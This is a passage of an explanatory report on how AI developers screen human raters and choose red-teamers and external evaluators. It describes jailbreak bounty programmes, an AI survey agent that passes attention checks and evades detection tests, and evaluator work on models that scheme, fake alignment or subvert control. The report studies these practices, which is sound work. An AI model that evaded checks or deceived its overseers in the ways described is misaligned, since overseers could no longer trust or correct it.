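| InstructGPT: recognising sensitive speech about different groups | OpenAI's researchers | The candidate's own statement | The question and the legal reason for it, but no scoring rule |
| OpenAI's summarisation work: speed and judgement | OpenAI's researchers | Speed and agreement with the researchers during paid training | The procedure, but neither minimum |
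| *Llama 2*: language and writing | Meta | A timed test and staff review of writing samples | The format, but no pass mark |
| *Llama 2*: judging replies | Meta | Agreement with team members on 31 questions | Pass mark of more than 26 |
| AlpacaFarm: judging replies | Five students on the project | Agreement with the students on 25 comparisons | Admission of the top 16 and later removal of one rater |
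| Anthropic, 2022: productivity | Anthropic, using a marketplace qualification | Amount of work done | Demographics and the decision not to filter by agreement |
| Mercor's expert panel, 2026: knowledge and communication | Mercor, for an unnamed AI developer | Structured interviews of about 20 minutes | Fields of expertise and interview length, in the Hackajob advertisement |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5: unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No further details of hiring or screening, according to Chalkidis |

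## How well does a screening test tell good raters from bad ones?

OpenAI used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers when selecting raters for InstructGPT, but a candidate's score on any one test depends partly on luck. Short tests keep out most people who guess, but they are much worse at separating a fairly good rater from a better one. Longer tests do this well but cost more, and they can't make up for wrong reference labels. In recent years organisations have also had to ask whether a human took the test and whether the same person will do the work.

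### What each check catches

A screening test, or qualification test, given before the paid work catches candidates who misunderstand the rubric or can't apply it. But it only shows what people can do when they know a job depends on it, and some will take less care once hired.

The organisation can catch that decline by mixing hidden items with reference labels into ordinary work, say one in every 20, and comparing the rater's answers with those labels. If the hidden items are typical and raters can't recognise them, accuracy on them is a fair estimate of accuracy on everything else. Raters who discuss the work online may learn to spot them, so the organisation has to keep writing new ones.

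An attention check catches raters who aren't reading. It is typically an instruction inside the text to ignore the question and choose a particular answer. Nobody can reasonably dispute the right answer, so raters rarely fail because of their opinions, but the result shows almost nothing about their judgement.

Repeating items tests whether raters give the same answer twice. A rater who answers a two-option question at random will contradict their first answer about half the time. This check needs no reference label, so the nurse in the earlier example would pass it by marking ordinary painkiller doses safe both times. Raters who make the same mistake twice, like those who misjudged the coffee claim, would also pass.

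Timing checks compare the time a rater spent with the time needed to read the material. They can catch someone who submits scores too quickly to have read an article, but they also flag fast readers. A long time is weak evidence that the rater read the article, because they may have taken a break.

### Luck and the length of the test

Suppose a rater has a true match rate *p*, the share of all possible test items on which they would give the reference label. If the test draws *n* items at random and the pass mark is *c*, the chance of passing is the chance of *c* or more matches:

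P(pass) = Σ (from k = c to n) C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items the rater gets right. The table applies this formula to two tests with the same 75% pass mark.

| True match rate | Chance of passing: 15 of 20 items | Chance of passing: 75 of 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing between two labels) | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 16% |
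| 80% | 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The short test is good at excluding guessers. But a rater who answers 70% of items correctly, and should fail, passes 42% of the time, and one who answers 80% correctly, and should pass, fails about 20% of the time. The standard deviation of the 70% rater's score is about ten percentage points on a 20-item test and just under five points on a 100-item test.

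The share of better raters among those who pass also depends on the candidate pool. If half the candidates are at 70% and half at 80%, about 66% of those who pass the short test are the better raters, compared with 85% for the long test. If only one candidate in five is at 80%, those shares fall to 33% for the short test and 58% for the long one, so most people who pass the short test are the weaker raters.

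At one minute per item and $15 an hour, the short test costs $5 per candidate and the long one $25. With the evenly split pool, the organisation spends about $12 on testing for each better rater it admits with the short test, and about $55 with the long one, which also requires 100 reference labels. It is cheaper to admit people on a short test and keep measuring them with hidden test items. If one item in 20 is a hidden test item, a rater who labels 2,000 items will have answered 100 of them during paid work.

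None of this helps with wrong reference labels. If 15 labels on a 100-item, two-option test are wrong, a rater who makes no mistakes scores 85, while one who makes exactly the same mistakes as the staff scores 100. Contested items cause a similar problem. The nurse matched 14 of 20 labels. If her true match rate is 70%, she has a 42% chance of passing the short test here but only a 16% chance of passing the long one.

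### An attempt to find dependable raters

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) combined several of these checks to find people on Mechanical Turk who could judge summaries. They admitted 200 candidates in four groups of 50. All the candidates were in the United States and had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The first stage was a qualification task. Candidates studied examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary was faithful to the article. The researchers compared the answers with their own ratings. An attention check eliminated 62 people. Of those who passed it, only 26 made at most one mistake, including eight who made none.

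Allowing no more than one mistake in 18 judgements is a strict standard for a short test. If the judgements are independent, a rater who agrees with the researchers 90% of the time would pass only about 45% of the time. The test probably excluded a fair number of good raters along with the bad ones.

The second stage tested endurance. The 26 could take on ten batches, each containing an article and four summaries to score from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the important points. Each batch took about five minutes. Twelve people, or 6% of those who started the screening, finished all ten and joined the final list. People could fail this stage only by stopping early, whatever scores they gave. The extra length was useful because the researchers found they needed at least eight batches, or 32 scores per person, to distinguish agreement among raters from noise.

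One of the twelve raters agreed with the others much less than the rest did. Zhang and colleagues found from the timing records that this person often submitted scores in less time than it would take to read the article. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha on the endurance task from 0.396 to 0.454. This rater had still passed the qualification task, the attention check and the endurance task.

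The researchers then gave the qualified raters a different task, comparing summaries with a reference summary. Eight of the twelve finished within a week and reached an alpha of 0.534. A group of 276 unscreened people who met the same basic requirements reached 0.080. Excluding those who worked too fast or did too little barely changed that figure, so haste alone did not explain the low alpha. Eight people recruited through CloudResearch, a company that supplies vetted participants, reached 0.513.

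Zhang and colleagues also write that their raters agreed better than experts did. On the endurance task, the best pair of raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, while agreement between pairs of three outside researchers reached only 0.268. But twelve raters form 66 pairs and three researchers only three, so the raters had many more chances to produce a high-scoring pair.

The study is good evidence that screening can find raters who agree with each other, but it leaves open whether those raters are accurate. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the qualified raters' scores and experts' scores was 0.03, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to tell whether the raters tracked the experts well, badly or not at all. The experts' scores were at least predictable, as GPT-4's scores had a correlation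 of 0.83 with them.

The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the twelve. It also relied on low-paid work from candidates. The qualification task paid $1, or $2 an hour by the paper's figures, and 174 of the 200 candidates went no further.

### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

Reference labels are expensive, and an organisation may not have any it trusts. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a four-step method for estimating each rater's error rates from the raters' own labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated the people in them appear, used this method to settle on one label per clip.

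1. Estimate the most likely label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and calculate how often each rater makes each kind of error.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing much.

In the full model, the labels in step 3 are probabilities. For item *i*,

P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k) × θ_2(k) × … × θ_M(k)

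Here π_k is the estimated share of items whose true label is *k*, and θ_m(k) is the estimated probability that rater *m* would give the label they gave if the true label were *k*. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

This can work much better than a majority vote. A rater who marks everything "safe" has no effect on the result, because their labels don't depend on the truth. Someone who has mixed up the two buttons is wrong nearly every time, so the model can learn to reverse their labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when several raters label the same items and may each have systematic biases.

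Problems arise when what looks like bias is really a difference of opinion. Suppose five raters label 100 replies. Apart from slips on about 5% of items, they all agree that 50 replies are safe and 20 are unsafe. The other 30 give ordinary doses of a painkiller. Three raters follow the developer's policy and mark these unsafe, while the other two, who are nurses, mark them safe.

A majority vote puts the 30 dose replies in the unsafe category, which now has 50 items. Step 2 then finds that the three policy raters are right 95% of the time. The nurses do just as well on safe replies, but appear to miss about 60% of the unsafe ones. In step 3, each policy rater is 19 times as likely to say "unsafe" about an unsafe reply as about a safe one (0.95 ÷ 0.05). A nurse's "safe" counts for little, because the model now expects nurses to say "safe" about most unsafe replies (0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63).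 With equal numbers in the two categories, the odds that a dose reply is unsafe are

19 × 19 × 19 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 2,700 to 1

Although the raters split three to two, the model gives the majority's answer a probability close to 1. It cannot represent two defensible answers, so it treats the nurses' consistent disagreement as consistent error. If three of the five raters had been nurses, the same procedure would have attributed the error to the policy raters. The method estimates accuracy relative to the best-supported consensus, which is a good stand-in for the truth only when most raters tend to be right.

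The multiplication also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Three raters who learned the same policy from the same trainer don't make independent errors, so the odds of 2,700 to 1 are far too high. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022), which uses the method to combine seizure detectors for newborns, states the independence assumption and adds that the procedure finds only a local best fit, so a different starting point may lead to a different answer.

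A later model, GLAD, allows items to differ in difficulty. It sets the chance of a correct label at 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is close to zero, even able raters are right only about half the time. Hard items can therefore explain some of the split over doses, so the split lowers the nurses' estimated ability less, but GLAD still assumes that each item has a single right answer.

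An organisation can also add its own labels to the model that estimates rater errors. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, fixed the answers for a trusted subset of items, with five independent labels each, and used them to set the starting estimate of each rater's errors. It also set a high starting estimate of accuracy for the project's in-house experts, so their labels carried more weight from the first round. This seems sensible for a task such as deciding whether a sound is present in a clip. On contested items, the starting labels would bring in the organisation's own position, just as a screening test does.

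### Raters who consult a language model

All these methods depend on the labels coming from the person who submits them. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asked people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and a text classifier, that they had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated about 30% for a similar task on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. Asking people not to use a model, and showing the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimate from 28% to 16%.

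Self-reports don't reliably reveal model use. Of 31 people who had left clear traces of it, such as fragments of ChatGPT's web page in their answers, only 11 admitted it. Model-assisted summaries also kept more of the abstracts' important keywords (40% against 31%), so a quality check could favour them. But they were much more alike, so a developer paying for varied human answers would have received good answers with less variety.

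These figures are from 2023 and concern writing, so they don't measure how often raters today ask a model which of two answers is better. Raters who do that leave no pasted text to detect. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a more recent pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but people also copy and paste for reasons other than using a model.

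Some direct evidence comes from the AI industry. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine, reports that a Scale AI programme in which experts were supposed to help train Google's systems received large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, incorrect information and what the documents called "GPT-generated thought processes". Many of the people responsible still got paid.

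Even honest raters change their answers when they see a model's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 raters. Those who saw a model's suggested labels were no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher for some categories when the researchers evaluated it against these labels instead of labels from unassisted raters.

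Shared use of a model also undermines checks that rely on agreement. Peer prediction methods need no reference labels and pay raters according to how informative their answers are about other raters' answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that standard versions fail when raters can all use the same low-effort signal, such as a model's output. Dawid–Skene has a similar weakness. If three of five raters consult the same model, those three look reliable and the two who did the work themselves look error-prone.

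### Automated respondents

Software can now complete a whole survey without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey respondent using OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. The program generated a persona with an age, income, education and home state, and stored its earlier answers. It paused for realistic reading times, moved the mouse like a person and typed one key at a time, with typos and corrections.

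Westwood ran a language-model program 300 times on each of 20 attention checks from published research. It failed ten of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. He also tried tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution exactly, and the program declined 97.7% of them. Its simulated reading times would presumably also defeat a simple timing check.

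This showed that such a respondent could exist, but did not measure how many there were. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

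A study funded by Prolific supports their view. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspected old-fashioned scripted bots because the flagged responses were poor, while chatbots they tested on the same survey did better than people. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

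The most useful evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that each caught many agents and failed fewer than 2% of people. The best test checked for unnatural typing and pasting. Others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Together, the five tests caught every commercial agent running on simple instructions and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the people.

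Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of these tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person group's. Some of the respondents who failed may have looked up or pasted in answers. Much of the older research on raters, including the search for dependable raters described above, used Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

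Wrongly failing even 2.4% of people matters when few candidates are programs. If 2% of candidates are programs and the tests catch them all, a platform that bans everyone who fails would still ban more people than programs.

One agent always got past the tests its designer tried to evade. The designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues regard the agent as impractical because each run took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23, while the survey paid $1. But that is about $17 an hour, which would leave a healthy profit on a specialist rating job that pays $50 or $100 an hour. The audit did not cover such jobs, and an agent would still need an account and a way to pass any interview.

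### Bought accounts and false credentials

People can buy accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates a black market in accounts for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for AI training work, and for similar services including CrowdGen and Prolific. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which summarizes a Business Insider investigation, counts at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists contacted it. The main AI training companies ban the trade and have safeguards against it. These figures don't show how many accounts buyers use.

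If the original owner of an account passed the screening test and built up a good record, anyone who buys the account inherits both. This weakens the argument that a long account history protects a platform, since buyers are partly paying for that history. Hidden items still help because they measure whoever is doing the work that day. They won't catch a competent buyer, though, so a developer that wanted raters from a particular country could end up with labels from somewhere else.

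The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk identification numbers. He concluded that an apparent bot is often someone in another country with little English who is trying to earn money from surveys.

Good figures on forged qualifications among raters are harder to find. OpenAI has described people using ChatGPT to mass-produce tailored résumés for remote technology jobs, and a similar method could work against a marketplace that hires by résumé. Interviews make this harder, but applicants can prepare for those too. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes candidates asking on Reddit how to pass Mercor's automated interview, and people with doctorates complaining that they can't see why some applicants succeed. Mercor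 says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that its screening is accurate, because a noisy test can reject just as many people.

Platforms have responded with identity checks and monitoring, which have raised privacy concerns. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier's tracking and biometric checks on October 27, 2026. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had made no finding by early November.

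## How are red-teamers chosen, vetted and assigned?

A developer with 50 raters can tolerate one poor rater, because the other 49 outweigh that person's labels. With red-teamers, the best result matters more than the average. If 49 people find nothing and one gets the model to give usable advice on making a weapon, the developer still has a serious problem.

If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

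P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten red-teamers each have an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 65%, but it stays close to 10% if they all think alike and try the same things.

The red-teamers with the highest individual scores don't always make the best team. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws and the developer can hire two of three candidates. Ana would find flaws 1 to 6, Ben flaws 1 to 5, and Chidi only flaws 9 and 10. A developer that ranks candidates by individual score would hire Ana and Ben, who would find six flaws between them, while Ana and Chidi would find eight.

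Screening tests are limited because, in practice, nobody has the full list of flaws in advance. The closest equivalent to a set of reference labels is a model with known flaws. A high score on that test shows that a candidate can find flaws the developer has already found. The test might exclude people with no aptitude for the work, but it could also exclude Chidi.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes training a model to attack other models and rewarding it for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Automated attackers otherwise tend to repeat known strategies or try new ones that don't work. A developer can't calculate the same reward for job applicants, so it has to use variety in their expertise, country and language as a rough substitute.

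### From questions to experts at OpenAI

According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's staff begin putting together a team for each round of testing by listing what they don't yet know about the model and drawing up threat models, which describe who might cause harm with it and how. Ideally, each area of testing then gets its own question or hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what".

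These questions determine which experts OpenAI needs. In medicine, one question is whether a model has become overconfident or invents more citations. A doctor is more likely to notice these problems than a general tester. For GPT-4, OpenAI's priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, OpenAI was more interested in people who knew about misleading pictures and biased portrayals.

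OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and know what the model can probably do. Outside experts can then add to the list. This order is sensible, but if the staff overlook a subject and nobody else adds it, OpenAI has no reason to invite the expert who would have pointed out the omission.

Ahmad and colleagues add that the ideal mix of red-teamers may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. They treat these characteristics as features of a good team, not as rules for hiring individuals. OpenAI had ruled out such hiring rules on legal grounds for InstructGPT's raters.

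The early teams were less varied than this ideal. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, mostly for their research or professional experience in particular risks. The GPT-4 System Card (2023), the safety report published with the model, acknowledges that the group leaned towards people who had higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking, Western countries. OpenAI thought its recruitment had probably favoured the risks that universities and AI companies already worried about.

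### The Red Teaming Network

In 2023, OpenAI moved from recruiting before each big launch to keeping a standing list of experts, the Red Teaming Network. OpenAI's open call gave seven criteria:

- expertise or experience in a relevant field
- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds, including traditionally underrepresented groups
- diverse geographic representation
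- fluency in more than one language
- technical ability, which was optional

The call gave no weights or pass marks. Several of the criteria describe a group better than a person, since no single applicant can be geographically diverse. OpenAI would have to compare each candidate with the people it had already admitted, which is how Chidi would get in. Requiring a passion for AI safety makes sense for people who will handle sensitive material, but it may exclude some good attackers who simply enjoy breaking things.

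After admitting people to the network, OpenAI selected members for each project according to fit, and it told applicants that they might work as little as five to ten hours a year. It also said it would emphasise new perspectives in later rounds. Rotating people in this way should reduce duplicated work. It also lets the company quietly stop using a member whose findings are inconvenient, and an outsider would have trouble telling that from an ordinary change in the subject being tested.

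The pool of suitable people may shrink as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect red-teamers will need more specialised knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Far fewer people can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work than can recognise a slur.

### Access and reports

After choosing the team, OpenAI decides which version of the model it will see. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access.

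| Version | What red-teamers can test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | The model's early underlying abilities | Harder to use, and unlike the version the public will get |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Refusals, and abilities added in later training | Does not show how safe the released version will be |
| Before release, with model and system safeguards | Some of the wider protections around the model | May lack the monitoring and enforcement used after release |
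| After release | The complete system, as users meet it | Users already have access |

The right red-teamer depends on which row of the rubric is being tested, but even an expert who meets every selection criterion may achieve little with the wrong model version or interface. A virologist trying to establish what a model knows about viruses will learn more from a version that doesn't refuse, whereas a specialist in evading safeguards needs them switched on. Some campaigns give red-teamers an ordinary chat window, and others give them direct programmatic access, which allows large-scale testing but requires coding skills.

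Red-teamers usually report in a set format. They record the prompt and the model's output, categorize the problem, rate its severity (for instance, low, medium or high) and explain the rating. OpenAI then decides whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the output violates it. If no policy applies, staff can write a new one or change what they want the model to do.

The company therefore makes the final decision about what counts as a failure, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that its expectations may differ from those of the red-teamers. But a red-teamer, unlike a rater in a screening test, can report a problem the rubric's writers never considered. People testing GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI used the finding to develop new safeguards and tests.

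Some experts who test models are closer to raters than to red-teamers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from what it calls subject-matter expert probing. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company invited experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version trained to answer every request. The experts scored how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. One extreme score is hard to interpret without the others, so the typical judgement matters, as it does with raters.

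### Anthropic's public call

Anthropic has described more exactly how it admits red-teamers. The company wanted to test filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field.

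*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Most came through an announcement on its website, and six through other routes. The programme ran on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Applicants described their experience of jailbreaking and answered open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers.

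The people invited included professors, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers, though most had tried jailbreaking before. Only about 183 became active, which Sharma and colleagues define as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Anthropic turned away about half of the applicants, and more than half of the people it invited then did little or nothing. Their inactivity, which no rubric governed, may have shaped the final group as much as Anthropic's selection did.

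Using a model to score the answers makes it possible to apply the same standard to the first application and the eight-hundredth, and avoids the risk that a reviewer will favour former colleagues. Scoring applicants on ethics also makes sense when the programme rewards people for getting dangerous answers out of a model.

The test still used Anthropic's models in several roles. Claude 3 Opus scored the applicants, the system under attack consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and filters built from it, and HackerOne's staff used Claude to grade the results. If these models share a blind spot, it could affect more than one stage. Claude 3 Opus might give an applicant with a strange but promising idea a low skill score because it failed to recognize why the idea would work, and the filters might be weak against the same idea for related reasons. This is a hypothesis, but a robustness test has the most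 to lose by rejecting such applicants.

Written answers also raise more ordinary problems. A fluent writer can appear to have made more effort than someone working in a second language. Applicants can ask a language model to write their answers, and the scoring model may give higher scores to prose similar to its own. The ethics score measures what applicants say about their ethics, which a dishonest applicant can easily fake.

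Anthropic invited about half of its 800 applicants, which limits the damage from a poor screening score. Suppose only one applicant could have broken the system, and the scores were unrelated to this ability. That person would have had about a 50% chance of being invited, and a 23% chance of being invited and taking an active part. With five such applicants, the chance that at least one took an active part rises to about 73%. The odds were better if the scores favoured people with the ability and worse if they penalised unusual thinkers. A developer could find out which by admitting a small random sample of low scorers and comparing their results with everyone else's.

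### Competitions

An open competition avoids most of this guesswork, because the organiser lets people try and rewards those who succeed. Ahmad and colleagues list public challenges and bounties among the ways to find outside red-teamers, and cite Twitter's bias bounty and a 2023 public challenge on generative AI. That challenge, held at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, drew more than 2,000 people.

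Competitions still select people, because entrants need time, equipment and money. Pay can also be uncertain. Anthropic's programme, which combined an application with prizes, offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of ten target questions the attack got answered. It paid a total of $95,000, including small fees for survey responses. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the work, which comes to roughly $20 an hour on average, or between $13 and $29 given the uncertainty in the estimate. Because payment depended on success, many participants would have earned much less. People with a secure income and spare time can take that risk more easily.

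A prize also concentrates effort on whatever the rules reward. Anthropic paid for answers to ten set questions, which made results easy to compare but gave nobody a financial reason to look for a different kind of failure. The organiser has to be careful what it shows to a large group of strangers. Anthropic chose questions it considered safe to share, and an open contest would be a poor place to test a model without safeguards.

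### Confidentiality and security

Developers have good reasons to choose red-teamers carefully. Red-teamers may see unreleased products and discover attacks that would be dangerous if other people repeated them before the developer fixed the flaw. Members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network therefore worked under non-disclosure agreements, some of them indefinite, although they could publish their other research.

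OpenAI has since released parts of its contracts with outside assessors. Under these terms, outputs from unreleased models and the assessors' own work product are confidential, and assessors need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Experts who want to publish freely may turn down such terms, so confidentiality rules also affect who becomes an assessor.

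An organisation with trustworthy staff can still be hacked, so vetting one that holds a developer's secrets has to cover its computer security as well as its people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the second, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information.

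### What red-teamers stand to gain

Employees can start early, know the system well and need no special permission to see it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend internal teams for work that outsiders can't practically do because of intellectual property or legal concerns. But employees may hold shares in the company, and a finding that delays a launch can cause problems for colleagues they see every day. Employees can also share assumptions with the people who built the safeguards.

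Outside contractors are more independent, but the developer decides whether to hire them again. OpenAI pledges that payment never depends on the results of an assessment. This removes the most direct incentive to report good news, though a contractor can still want to be easy to work with. A bounty has almost the opposite effect, because bounty hunters earn money only if they find a flaw, which gives them a reason to present a minor one as severe.

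Volunteers can also have conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues warn of "picking early winners", since red-teamers with research or business interests can gain an advantage from seeing a model before everyone else. A scientist who tests a model unpaid, for example, might be the first to publish a paper about it. In 2023, OpenAI listed having no conflicts of interest as a criterion for its network, but a year later its researchers wrote that red-teamers often have other stakes. Excluding everyone with a stake would rule out many of the people who know the subject best. It seems more realistic to disclose these stakes and choose people with different interests.

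Ahmad and colleagues note that thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can harm red-teamers psychologically, especially those from marginalised groups. These were among the people OpenAI most wanted to recruit, so a fair selection process has to include decent pay, informed consent and support.

### Criteria for outside evaluators

Public authorities have begun to set qualifications for organisations that test AI systems. Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree, in many cases, to appoint independent outside evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency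 and would give people a way to report misconduct. A public register makes it easier to check an auditor's record, but it does not determine who assigns auditors to companies.

The largest developers have started choosing evaluators to work inside their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised continuing, employee-like access for a team of outside evaluators and named METR as an example. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

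Anthropic published its requirements for independent evaluators in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) defines expertise as being able to assess advanced models and understanding how an evaluation can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Independence means owning no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) lists access and freedom to publish as the other two requirements. Both depend mostly on Anthropic, so they are conditions of the arrangement more than qualifications a candidate must have.

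Anthropic announced its first employee-like team, from METR, in the same post. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year, and Amodei had named it a month earlier. Readers could not compare METR with other candidates using criteria published beforehand, though nothing suggests it was a bad choice.

Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. METR's six staff have the highest level. They use company hardware and internal systems, and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and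 wider publication rights after its current review, an arrangement that gives any evaluator hoping for more access a reason to please the company.

Money complicates the independence requirement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying for the work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on one client's fees, but it could still value the relationship.

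Red-teamers with more expertise also tend to be less independent, because people who know how to test the most advanced models often know the people who build them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. The comparison with auditing is fair, but auditors come from a large profession. A strict rule on friendships might leave very few candidates for AI evaluation today.

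In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Each organisation has its own question to study, much as in OpenAI's red-teaming.

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a second assessment of the company's monitoring.
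- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests of alignment.
- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training.

Some red-teamers already know the company well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to prevent models from scheming. Apollo will now assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. Apollo's experience should help it find problems quickly, but it may also have come to share some of OpenAI's assumptions.

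Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He approves of all four choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

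OpenAI also has some control over which employees the assessors can interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that evaluators discover what they have missed through such conversations. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluation.

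## Does selecting raters for agreement create the agreement that is reported?

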